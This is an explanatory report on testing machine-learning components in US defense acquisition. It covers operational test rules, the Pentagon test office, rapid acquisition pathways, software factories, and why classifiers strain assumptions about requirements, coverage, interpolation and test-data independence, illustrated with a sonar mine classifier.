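# Testing machine learning in US defense software factories, rapid prototypes and operational test

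## How US defense tests systems, and the faster routes to the field

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about how a system behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. The US Department of Defense uses it to help decide whether to send a new aircraft, radar or piece of software to the troops. The department built most of its test doctrine around hardware that engineers specify in advance and change slowly. A growing share of what it buys now contains learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video is a common example. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026), of Purdue University, put the department's fiscal 2026 portfolio for autonomy and AI at $13.4 billion.

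Some of this money moves through purchasing routes that Congress and the Pentagon created for speed. Programs on those routes shrink, postpone or drop some tests. The people who decide whether a learned component is good enough to field may therefore have less time and fewer test obligations than they would in a traditional program. The rules they work under are mostly public, but the results from particular programs are often classified or unpublished.

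In 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Defense rebranded as the Department of War, although formally changing the name requires an act of Congress. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term changes no existing AI regulation and that the office's programs continue. Nearly all the documents on testing use the older names, so this report uses "Department of Defense" and "CDAO".

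### Developmental and operational test

Developmental testing is done while a system is still being built, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. Contractors and the government both run developmental tests, but only the government runs operational ones, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

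In a developmental test of the drone with software that marks vehicles, engineers might park forty trucks on a range, fly the drone over them and count how many the software marks. In an operational test, a regular unit would fly the drone against an opposing force that hides its trucks under nets and jams the radio link, and evaluators would check whether the unit found the trucks in time to act. A drone can do well on the range and still be of little use to the unit, perhaps because the markings arrive too late or operators have stopped trusting them.

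The main rulebook is the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It limits the contractor's employees in operational tests to the role they would have in real deployments. Otherwise, an engineer who wrote the software could work around weak spots that a young corporal wouldn't know how to avoid.

Operational testers judge a system by three main criteria. *Operational effectiveness* is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, including when an enemy interferes or other users crowd the radio spectrum. Because this criterion concerns the unit's performance, a classifier's accuracy is evidence of effectiveness but doesn't establish it. *Operational suitability* is how well people can put the system into field use and keep it there. This includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training, the human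 interface and the ability to work with other systems. *Survivability* is how well the system and its users can withstand an attack, whether by missile or cyber intrusion, and resume the mission. For weapons, testers also assess lethality. They examine survivability and lethality partly through live-fire tests, which expose a combat-ready system to real or surrogate threats, or fire a weapon at realistic targets.

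Each service has its own operational test agency, separate from the programs that build the systems:

- Army: the Army Test and Evaluation Command
- Navy: the Operational Test and Evaluation Force
- Air Force: the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center
- Marine Corps: the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity

Under the Department of Defense instruction, these agencies report directly to the chief of their service. The Army's command also runs developmental tests, while the Air Force gives those to a separate Air Force Test Center. Developmental and operational testers share data and plan some events together, which the Pentagon calls integrated testing.

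Operational tests take several forms. The fullest is the *initial operational test*, a dedicated field test of a system that matches what the troops will receive. An *operational assessment* is a smaller event, often on an unfinished system, that gives a preliminary judgment. A *follow-on operational test* checks a fielded system again after a modification, a change of mission or a drop in performance. An *operational demonstration* is used for the middle tier of acquisition, one of the faster routes. For systems that contain AI, the operational test agencies follow a separate manual, *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect the same day as the instruction.

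### The Pentagon test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), or the Pentagon test office for short, sits above the service agencies. Congress created it in 1983. Until then, a single director had handled both developmental and operational test, according to the Department of Defense's test report for that fiscal year. The services already had their own test agencies, but Congress had little reason to trust the test information it received.

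GAO described the problems in testimony that June, *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983). Test ranges lacked aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare, and the department was fielding major weapons "with little or no knowledge of their actual performance capabilities." Officials gave test results too little weight when a program had high priority or influential supporters. The data sheets sent to Congress left out test results, conclusions and known weaknesses. GAO backed a bill to create an independent director. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* says Congress passed it over "vehement objections" from Pentagon leadership. The Project On Government Oversight, in *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, says the aim was permanent protection from the procurement bureaucracy. Both organizations argue for a strong test office,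 but their account is consistent with GAO's testimony.

The law protects the director's independence in a few ways. Under *10 USC 139*, the section of the U.S. Code that creates the post, the President appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. By law, the director's reports go directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, as an older DOT&E summary notes, so no program manager can edit them first.

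DOT&E runs no tests itself. It keeps an oversight list, and for programs on that list it approves the test strategy and the operational test plan before testing starts. Its staff observe the tests and analyze the data independently of the service agency, and the office publishes an annual report. The largest programs cannot go beyond a low initial rate of production until the director has delivered a report on the initial operational test. Acquisition officials then decide whether to increase production, and a poor finding does not by itself prevent them from doing so. The list held 173 programs in 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the office had difficulty handling this workload after large staff cuts in 2025.

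### The faster routes

In June 2025, GAO reported an average of about 12 years to a first usable capability across 79 major weapon programs. The department had reorganized its purchasing rules into six pathways in 2020 so that software and urgent purchases would not have to follow the same steps as major systems such as submarines. Two of the six are the fast routes most relevant here. A third fast route, the Defense Innovation Unit's prototypes, is based on a type of contract rather than a pathway and can feed into any of the six.

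**The Software Acquisition Pathway** is the procurement route for software delivered in frequent increments. A 2025 directive made it the standard route for software in both business and weapon systems, according to *Software Acquisition*, a guide by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff. A program first writes its strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support in a planning phase, then develops the software in short cycles in an execution phase. It must deliver a first working increment within a year of committing funds, and new capability at least once a year after that.

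The test strategy is compulsory, but two passages of the 2024 instruction are hard to reconcile on which operational test must follow. One requires an initial operational test before fielding on this pathway and rules out a smaller operational assessment as a substitute. The other allows either event for a release, depending on how critical the new capability is to the mission. The operational test agency chooses which to run, and the Pentagon test office must approve the choice if the program is on the oversight list. A program manager with a yearly deadline will naturally prefer the passage that permits the smaller event. Operational testers are also supposed to follow the tests inside the development pipeline, but only "as resources allow."

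Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, software on this pathway does not count as a major defense acquisition program unless a senior official specifically designates it as one. Major programs face a hard stop before full production, and the Pentagon test office must by law approve every operational test plan for them. Software without that designation does not automatically receive this oversight, but the office can still add it to its oversight list because of its cost, importance in combat or congressional interest.

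**The middle tier of acquisition** is for prototypes and proven products that a service wants within five years. Rapid prototyping is meant to field a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves some usable capability behind. Rapid fielding is meant to start production within six months. The statute exempts both from the department's main acquisition directive and its old system for approving requirements. Managers may seek quick waivers from other regulations, but only Congress can waive a statute.

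A middle-tier program must have a test strategy and test plans before it formally enters the route, and it must hold an operational demonstration. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* describes this as an event that the operational test agency plans and conducts with representative units, missions and environments, either in stages or all at once. If the system will move to another pathway, the demonstration supports only a preliminary evaluation, and the full test comes later. If the system will go straight into regular service, testers must run the demonstration as though it were an initial operational test. Follow-on operational tests do not apply to middle-tier programs.

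The department's instruction ties the full-strength test to a system's departure from the middle tier, and has no clear rule for a system that stays. The current statute, which became law two weeks after the instruction was issued, lets a service extend a program that has fielded something for further five-year periods, without limit. Staff of the Pentagon test office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests, though GAO's summary gives no example of a program that has done so. Still, the office oversees few middle-tier programs, with just 15 on its list in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

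The **Defense Innovation Unit**, a Pentagon organization founded in 2015, looks for commercial technology with military uses. Most of its prototypes run under other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the normal procurement rules. (Pentagon documents confusingly shorten both "other transaction agreement" and "operational test agency" to OTA.) The company and the government agree on what the prototype must do. If the government chose the company competitively and the company completes the project successfully, the law allows a production contract without a new competition.

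The law does not require an operational test for that step. The agreement defines "successfully", so the standard might be a demanding field trial with troops or a demonstration in good weather. Independent testing generally begins when a service takes the product into one of the regular pathways, and it follows that pathway's rules. It can come earlier, since an agreement of this kind may be part of a middle-tier program and the Pentagon test office may put an important prototyping effort on its list. A 2026 proposal from the House Armed Services Committee would require the unit to work with the services' acquisition executives on moving its products to the services.

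All these rules are under revision. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 has a section headed "Reduce Test Oversight," and the committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* for the fiscal 2026 defense bill lists an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new capabilities. A month after the strategy appeared, Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that managers should be able to lower a requirement when meeting it in full would put the program behind schedule, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon moves to slash oversight in modeling, simulation, boosts flexibility for testers* (2025). This would affect testers, because they measure systems partly against requirements. In mid-2026 the December 2024 instruction was still the newest operational test policy in DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

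### Software factories and continuous authorization

A software factory is a military organization with shared tools and an automated pipeline for building, testing and releasing software often. A developer submits a change, and the pipeline compiles it, runs tests and security scans on it, and moves it through a series of separate computing environments toward live use. At control gates between the stages, someone decides whether the software may go on.

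Who tests the software depends partly on who owns and operates the factory. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) describes three arrangements. In a contractor's own factory, the contractor tests during development and shares the data with the government. If the government owns the factory and a contractor operates it, the two split the testing. In an all-government factory, the developers and the program's test team control the whole process. In the manual's general model, the development team decides at the early gates. The product owner, who belongs to the effort that produced the software and sets its priorities on behalf of its users, decides on release and deployment. Test organizations help write the criteria and supply evidence.

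The best-known factories do different jobs. Kessel Run, an Air Force unit in Boston set up in 2017, writes software for the centers that plan and direct air campaigns. An early success was a tool for scheduling tanker aircraft, which staff had done on a whiteboard. Platform One, also from the Air Force, mainly supplies other programs with ready-made pipeline tools and security-checked software packages. The Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, trains soldiers to build applications themselves.

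A security rule can slow frequent releases. Before a system may operate on a military network, a senior official must accept its cybersecurity risk and sign an authorization to operate. This can take months, and a significant change can trigger a new review. A *continuous authorization to operate* is standing approval for the pipeline and the team that runs it, so each release needs no separate approval. Under a 2022 Pentagon memo, an organization earns one by continuously monitoring its security controls, actively defending its systems against attack and building its software through an approved, secure process.

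The authorization covers cybersecurity risk and is not evidence that the software does its job. A classifier that misses half the trucks in its images can pass every scan in an authorized pipeline, because missing trucks is not a security vulnerability. The authorization also does not replace an operational test or the separate certification that a new capability can exchange data with other systems.

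### The machine-learning vocabulary

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, here "vehicle" or "no vehicle." Its developers divide a large set of images that people have already labeled into three parts. An automatic procedure uses the *training data* to adjust the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The developers use the *validation data* to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They hold back the *test data* until the end to estimate how well the finished model will do on images it has not processed before.

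Developers separate training, validation and test data because a model can partly memorize its training images, and because the version that scores best out of fifty on the validation data does so partly by luck. Test scores become misleading in the same way if developers keep checking them and adjusting the model. An *independent test dataset* guards against this, since the developers never see it. Under the Department of Defense instruction, the program manager for an AI-enabled system appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test organizations identify the datasets they need for independent tests.

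Two measures recur in almost every test of a classifier:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all vehicles actually present

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images contain a vehicle. The classifier flags 90 images, 72 of which do contain one. Its precision is 72 ÷ 90, or 80%, and its recall is 72 ÷ 100, or 72%. Its accuracy, the share of all images it labels correctly, is about 95%, but that figure is misleading because a program that always answered "no vehicle" would score 90%. Developers can usually raise recall by letting the classifier flag images on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the mission. Many false alarms may be acceptable to an analyst searching for a missile launcher but not to a crew choosing a target.

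*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Even a mild shift can greatly reduce precision. Suppose the same classifier is used in a region where only 10 images in 1,000 contain a vehicle, and it still has a recall of 72% and wrongly flags 2% of the empty images. It will flag about 27 images, of which about 7 contain a vehicle. Its precision has fallen from 80% to roughly 27%, even though the model has not changed. Snow, a new camera or better camouflage can also reduce recall, and testers cannot measure that drop with the old test data.

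Unlike conventional software, which usually changes when someone releases a new version, a learned component can get worse while its code stays the same, because the conditions it operates in have changed. Lugo and Davis therefore argue that such components need monitoring, retraining and fresh validation for as long as they are in use. When they traced a hypothetical AI program through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, they found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model and what to do when its performance declines.

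## Which assumptions of test doctrine fail for learned components

A test team cannot fire a torpedo in every sea, so it fires a few and relies on assumptions about how torpedoes and their software behave elsewhere. Learned components strain six of these assumptions. The problem is specific to machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes older AI programs, which follow rules that people wrote, as "just software," and standard software tests work on them.

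A hypothetical Navy underwater vehicle surveys the seabed with sonar. A mine reflects sound and appears in the sonar image as a bright spot, with a dark shadow behind it where no sound reached the bottom. A classifier on the vehicle labels each object "mine" or "not a mine." This is fairly easy on flat sand, but on rock, boulders also make bright spots and shadows. Sand ripples make dark bands, and in mud a mine may sink until little of it shows.

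### Requirements define correct behavior

A tester compares what a system did with what it should have done, which assumes that somebody has written down what it should do. For the vehicle's depth gauge, a formula gives the correct reading at any water pressure. Air Force testers likewise measure an aircraft against key performance parameters, which are mostly fixed figures set during design.

Nobody can write such a specification for the classifier. If engineers could state exactly how a mine looks on every seabed, they would program that rule and need no training data. Instead, they supply labeled examples, and the requirement is reduced to a score, such as "find 90% of the mines in the test set." Software testers call a reliable source of right answers a *test oracle*. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points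 out that tests of learned components usually lack one. For example, testers may not know whether an object in the mud is a mine until a diver inspects it.

An overall score also may not show where the failures are. Suppose a classifier finds 156 of 160 mines on flat sand and 24 of 40 on rippled sand, for a total of 180 out of 200, or 90%. A tester could truthfully report that the classifier met its requirement, and a commander could then use it in a channel with rippled sand, where it finds only 60% of the mines.

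One way to test without an oracle is *metamorphic testing*, which checks that related inputs produce consistent outputs. For example, mirroring a sonar image is like passing the object on its other side, so the label should stay the same. This catches some faults, but a classifier that misses a mine in both the original and mirrored images still passes.

Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applied computer vision to drone video, had no formal performance requirements for its models, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). After laboratory and flight tests, Maven's staff and the operators decided together whether a model did well enough compared with the same work done without AI. The comparison was sensible, but such a decision depends heavily on who makes it. Strict requirements carry a risk too, because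 a program could reject a model that did better than expected overall but missed one narrowly defined target.

### Code coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Line coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes tried at the program's if-then decisions. For mission-critical software, testers often use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's result.

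These measures work because programmers write different code for different situations. Suppose the vehicle's control software contains the rule "if the battery is low or the hull leaks, surface." If the tests never simulate a leak, MC/DC exposes the gap. Low coverage shows that the testers missed something, although full coverage doesn't prove that the program is right.

A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, runs much the same code whether the image shows sand or rock. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored values, adds up the results and passes on a number. The stored values hold the knowledge about mines, and coverage does not examine them. One picture of flat sand could therefore bring line coverage close to 100%, and a tester who read that figure in the ordinary way would conclude that the tests had exercised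 the classifier thoroughly, even if they included no pictures of rocks.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that structural coverage does not apply to learned components. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) calls it inadequate, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), which the Pentagon test office sponsored, agrees. These sources are not fully independent. Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech co-wrote the work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues and led the research center's study, and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* refers readers to Chandrasekaran and colleagues for the details. But the argument follows from how a network computes, so it does not depend on how many sources make it.

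Researchers have tried to find a substitute. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Later studies found little or no correlation between neuron coverage and how well the tests probed the network, and tests generated to raise it were sometimes unrealistic. Two other measures describe the data. *Surprise adequacy* measures how much the test images differ from the training images, but it requires too much computation for large datasets. *Combinatorial coverage* records which combinations of conditions a dataset contains, such as a cylindrical mine on rock in shallow water. Chandrasekaran and colleagues criticize both for relating the test data to the training data and ignoring the environment where the model will be used.

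Code coverage is still useful for the hand-written software around the classifier, such as the code that reads the sonar files or steers the vehicle.

### Performance between the tested conditions

In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions in a planned pattern, fit a curve or surface to the results, and use it to estimate performance at the conditions in between. This saves many trials, but it works only if performance changes smoothly.

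The performance of physical systems usually changes gradually with conditions. A sonar's range, for example, shrinks gradually as the sea gets noisier. Engineers know where the exceptions are, so testers can run extra trials around those points. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the examples of aircraft near the speed of sound and of voice links, which become much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where performance will change suddenly. The sudden changes may also be scattered through the middle of the range of conditions, where a tester would not think to look for them.

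Suppose the Navy tests the classifier on ripples 5 centimeters high, where it finds 92% of the mines, and on ripples 15 centimeters high, where it finds 88%. The fitted line predicts 90% at 10 centimeters. But ripples of that height cast shadows about as long as a mine's, and the classifier has learned to rely on shadows, so it finds only half the mines. The results at the two tested heights give no sign of this. In a designed experiment, analysts also use the scatter at the tested points to estimate the possible error between them, so they would report a narrow margin around the wrong number. The Navy would then tell the fleet that the classifier works on ripples from 5 to 15 centimeters high.

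The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may still be adequate for measuring the average. To find the worst cases, testers use each result to choose the next trial. For example, if recall dips slightly at 8 centimeters, they try 9. Such searches need many trials, and the software tools for them assume that testers already have a simulator approved for the purpose. If the simulated ripples are more even than real ones, the search may find failures that would never happen at sea and miss real ones.

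The Acquisition Innovation Research Center has worked on the related problem of finding which conditions affect a model's performance. In its method, called *systematic inclusion/exclusion*, researchers train a series of models that differ only in their training data. Each model's data leaves out one combination of conditions, such as buried mines in mud, and the researchers test the model on that combination. If it does nearly as well as a model trained on every combination, what it learned from other conditions has carried over. If it does much worse, the combination helps define the limits within which users can rely on the model. The method needs a separate training run for each combination, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

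### The tested model and the fielded model

An initial operational test is supposed to use the same system that the troops will receive. Torpedoes come reasonably close to meeting this requirement because the factory builds them all from the same drawings, inspectors measure the parts, and a slightly heavier casing changes a torpedo's behavior only slightly.

The sonar classifier may pass its tests on a powerful workstation and then go through *quantization*, which stores its internal values less precisely so that the model fits on the vehicle's small computer. Developers may also convert it to a different software format. Both steps can change the model's answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that a quantized model can be less accurate, less robust and sometimes slower than the original. They cite an analysis of 304 deployment faults that developers had discussed online, about 48%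 of which arose during conversion. The analysis covered only faults, so this figure does not show how often conversion goes wrong. After quantization, the classifier might no longer distinguish a half-buried mine from the mud around it. The test report would then overstate the performance of the classifier on the vehicle, though the tested and installed versions might carry the same version number.

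Developers cannot count on reproducing the tested model by retraining, either. The Department of Defense warns in its 2024 manual for operational testers that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Training usually starts from random values and takes the images in random order, and a newer version of a software library can add differences. A second model might find 90% of the mines, as the first did, but miss different ones.

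Behavior also depends on settings outside the model. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could subvert a system by editing a configuration file, for example to change the threshold at which the system acts. A well-meaning operator who is tired of false alarms could make the same change. Testers who record only the model's version would not notice either change.

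### Combining parts that passed separately

Traditional testing moves from components to the assembled system and then to operational trials, usually without returning to an earlier stage. Engineers can calculate some properties of the system from those of its components. If each of two pumps fails on one dive in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one dive in a million.

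Suppose the Navy installs two classifiers from different companies, and each misses 10% of the mines. If both companies trained mostly on images of sand, both classifiers may miss half-buried mines, and the two might miss the same 8% of mines. A tester who multiplied the two miss rates would expect both to miss only 1%.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars at the chipmaker NVIDIA told the National Academies committee that no known technique can analyze the shared causes of failure in deep neural networks. They described an alternative that pairs a network with rule-based software and uses a third component to choose between the two answers. Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if engineers can show that the network and the rule-based software fail independently. That would be hard to show for two detectors that receive the same poor sonar image.

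Two components can also pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose a contractor installs a new noise filter ahead of a classifier that looks for mines. The filter passes its test because human analysts find the images clearer, and the classifier has already passed on unfiltered images. Together they miss mines because the filter removes a texture that the classifier had learned to use. Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories therefore assess a model as part of its system, including the steps that prepare its data. The Defense Department's manual likewise tells operational testers to concentrate on models as integrated with the rest of the system.

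Existing tools have lagged behind this advice. One developer on Project Maven cut the time needed to evaluate vendors' models from months to hours, but the National Academies committee found that the techniques still measured a model's accuracy in isolation.

### Repeated trials are independent

If the Navy fires 20 torpedoes, each shot uses a different torpedo in somewhat different water, so each adds information. The usual statistical methods treat such trials as independent.

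A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so repeating that image a thousand times adds no information. Images that are almost the same add little. If a vehicle passes 40 times over 10 dummy mines in one sandy bay, it collects 400 images of the same 10 mines on the same sand. A margin of error that treats those images as if they were independent trials would be far too narrow. Adding vehicles doesn't solve the problem, because 20 vehicles with the same model may all miss the same mine, whereas 20 human operators probably would not.

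Reliability measures have a similar weakness. Testers often report the average time between failures, which makes sense for a motor that wears out. Software does not wear out, and the Defense Department's guidebook describes errors in learned components as unpredictable in timing and size. A tester might report high reliability after a learned component runs for 200 hours over sand without a miss, but that result is little evidence of how it will perform in its first hour over rock.

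Trials also lose their independence if developers add the missed mines to the training data and then repeat the run over the same bay.

### How much of this is new

An experienced tester could reply that most of these problems are old. Radars miss targets at random, and missile programs have always had to draw conclusions from a few expensive shots. Nobody can fully explain how a human sonar operator tells a mine from a rock, but navies train operators, test them on a sample of cases and send them to sea.

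The National Academies committee accepted a good deal of this. Its summary says that testing AI has much in common with testing aircraft, weapons and sensors, and that the same basic engineering principles apply. The summary lists non-deterministic behavior among the major differences, but a later chapter explains that most trained models are deterministic. The randomness comes from the data they receive, which every sensing system has to cope with, so randomness alone is a poor reason to rewrite test doctrine.

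Existing statistical methods are enough to handle trials of learned components that are not independent. Testers can easily make the mistake of counting repeated images of the same mine or site as independent trials, but statisticians have long known how to handle repeated measurements of the same object, and a competent tester would count mines and sites instead of images. Shared failures are also not unique to learned components, since copies of ordinary software fail together too.

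Combining parts and fielding changed versions also cause problems in conventional systems, but those problems are harder to handle with learned components. Reliability engineers already worry about two pumps that share a power supply, and the Navy already updates ordinary software. But an engineer can trace a power cable, or argue from the drawings that a new bracket will not affect a torpedo's guidance. Retraining can change millions of values in a model at once, and nobody can reliably determine the effect by inspecting those values, so testers have to test the model again.

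The difference in requirements is also partly a matter of degree. A radar requirement is statistical too, since it specifies the probability of detecting a target of a given size at a given range. But the radar engineer knows from physics which quantities belong in the requirement. For the sonar classifier, the height of the ripples may be decisive, and nobody may think to list it until the classifier fails.

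The criticism of code coverage still holds, but it is narrow. Nobody qualified radar antennas or human crews by measuring code coverage, so experience with them does not help here. The danger of relying on coverage is greatest in a software factory, where the pipeline may generate a coverage figure for the model as it does for everything else.

The most serious loss is the assumption that a system will perform predictably between tested conditions. Learned components differ most from people here. An operator who recognizes mines on low and high ripples will almost certainly recognize them on medium ones, but a learned component may not. The National Academies committee pointed to this kind of failure when it described what is unusual about many AI models. Their response to noisy or corrupted data is poorly understood, and they break down in ways that people don't expect.

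Even so, the tester's reply is partly right. A tiny change to a single image may flip a model's answer even while its recall over thousands of images varies smoothly, and in that case a designed experiment gives a sound estimate of average recall. That average may be enough for a first survey that other vehicles will repeat, but it is not enough for declaring a channel safe, because one missed mine can sink a ship. So few test results are public that outsiders cannot easily judge how often military classifiers have failures that the average hides.

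### Air Force practice in 2023 and the rules since

In a 2023 study requested by the Department of the Air Force, a National Academies committee found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and relied largely on improvised methods. Its traditional sequence of developmental test, operational test and fielding did not suit models that need regular retraining. The units that would receive the models lacked the staff and equipment to monitor, retrain or recertify them, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this."

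The Pentagon test office had not published formal guidance on testing AI. One of its officials acknowledged that its established test designs were insufficient and that it had no proven replacements. The committee also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to change practice across the Department of the Air Force. It recommended giving that authority to a general or senior civilian.

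However, the committee found that most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial practices, and it thought the department was no further behind than most other government agencies. Its unflattering comparison of the department with industry also warrants some caution, because the committee drew on briefings from companies such as NVIDIA and from contractors that develop AI testing tools for the Pentagon.

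The lack of formal guidance is the gap the Pentagon has most clearly closed. The manual of December 2024 gives operational testers procedures for AI, and the guidebook of February 2025 advises developmental testers. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on autonomous systems that September. The manual now covers several of the problems described above. Testers must consider the effects of compressing or converting a model, and they must define what counts as an adequate test. The manual's suggested measures compare the test data with the training data and with the system's operating environment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had found that existing measures lacked the comparison with the operating environment.

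Three months before the manual took effect, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center described methods for judging whether machine learning has been tested adequately as "nascent," so testers must now set a standard without an agreed way to measure it. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples such as the sonar images. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so it offers little help with AI agents, which call further assumptions of test doctrine into question.

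## Test data and measurement of the model by itself

For supervised models such as the sonar classifier, the Department of Defense manual of December 2024 first requires a plan that separates four datasets and limits who may use each one. Most of the manual concerns the complete system in operation.

| Dataset | Who has it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Fitting the model; never evidence of operational performance |
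| Validation | Developers | Checking progress and choosing settings during training |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring what the finished model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measuring performance in operational conditions, including unfamiliar ones |

Developers and testers share the third set so that they evaluate the model in the same way. If the developer reports 91% recall and the tester gets 84% on the same images, the gap cannot come from the data, so both can look for a difference in software or settings. The fourth set exists because developers who have the third set can also tune the model to it, even without meaning to.

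### The independent test set

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. Under the manual, testers should base it on existing scenarios, such as those used in defense planning, and make sure that it represents operations and allows for faulty inputs. For the Navy's classifier, the set might contain sonar images from harbors in a war plan, including some with gaps where the sonar lost a few pulses.

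The ban on shared items still allows nearly identical images to appear in both the training and independent sets. A vehicle that passes a dummy mine records dozens of such images, and each counts as a separate item, so a developer could train on one while a tester puts the next in the independent set. The score would then partly reflect the model's memorization of that mine. Testers can prevent this by assigning all images of a mine, or better still all images from a site, to a single dataset.

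A test set can also be separate from the training data and still be too easy. The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 says developers commonly set aside 10% to 30% of their data for testing and sometimes divide that share into a shared set and one or more independent sets. It advises testers to check that the portions are statistically similar. But an independent set made this way has the same gaps as the training data. For example, if the Navy collected every image over sand, testing on any subset of those images will not show how well the classifier works over mud.

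The portions can also share a false clue. For example, the crew may have lowered every dummy mine on a line that left a thin bright streak in each image. A classifier that relies on the streak will score well on all four datasets and then miss real mines, which have no line.

The manual therefore requires the independent set to contain new kinds of examples alongside familiar ones. Testers should report results for the two separately, because the combined figure depends on the mixture they chose. If the classifier finds 184 of 200 mines in familiar conditions and 70 of 100 in unfamiliar ones, its overall recall is about 85%. With 100 familiar and 200 unfamiliar cases, and the same recall in each condition, the overall figure would be about 77%.

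Testers have to judge how unfamiliar the new examples should be. According to the guidebook, data too close to the training set reveal little about other conditions, while data too far from it may make the model fail without helping anyone evaluate it. Images from a type of sonar that the Navy will never buy would be too far. The guidebook expects programs to rely on experts to judge how well the data match the operating environment until later test results are available.

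The independent set must also grow, because an enemy may introduce a mine with a new shape or the fleet may move to a different sea. According to the manual, requirements and test plans should define this growth. Defining it early also protects the vendor, who could otherwise face a harder standard after signing the contract. Growth makes scores harder to compare. If recall falls from 90% to 86% after testers add images of mud, the model may not have changed. Testers can keep the older images as a fixed group with its own score, and anyone comparing two versions of a model should run both on the same images.

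Testers also should not use all their data at once. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of briefing slides based on the office's experience supporting AI programs, warns that testers "will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" when they divide data. It advises them to save some for later.

The operational test agency and the program's trusted agent are responsible for withholding the independent data. The program manager appoints that agent and also has a schedule to meet, so the agent's independence depends partly on whom the manager chooses.

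### When a vendor owns the data

These rules are easiest to follow when the government owns the data. A vendor that collected and labeled its own images may regard them, its synthetic images and its training methods as trade secrets. Under the Department of Defense manual, the program manager is responsible for getting the test team the relevant datasets, the trained models and the rights to use them, and test organizations are to help the program manager write access into the contract. That access should cover the training and validation data, the model's structure and stored values, the training settings and the developer's computing environment.

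In practice, testers get only the data that the contract provides. The guidebook suggests that a program could invite bids at several levels of data sharing, and that testers should estimate how much testing time and money each level would save. Without those estimates, a program office may see what the data would cost but overlook the extra time and money needed to test without them. The guidebook recommends involving testers as early as the first requests for information to industry, long before a formal program exists.

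A vendor might sell the Navy a finished classifier and keep all its data. The Navy could still collect sonar images and measure the classifier on them, which is the most important test. But testers would not know which seabeds the vendor's data covered, so they could not tell which of their own test conditions were missing from that data. They also could not check the vendor's labels or find out whether the vendor had trained on some of the Navy's test images. This could have happened if the Navy once released the images or lent them to contractors. Testers can rule it out by collecting new images after the vendor delivers the final model, though this requires another trip to sea.

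If the classifier runs only on the vendor's servers, testers must send their withheld images to the vendor, and the images are then no longer secret from the developer. Running a copy on government computers avoids this problem.

Sometimes the government cannot run the model separately because it comes sealed inside a larger product, so testers may never learn the model's own recall. The guidebook advises them to test the whole product for failures typical of learned components, such as large reactions to small changes in input, and to make more use of simulation.

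### Checking the data and choosing the measures

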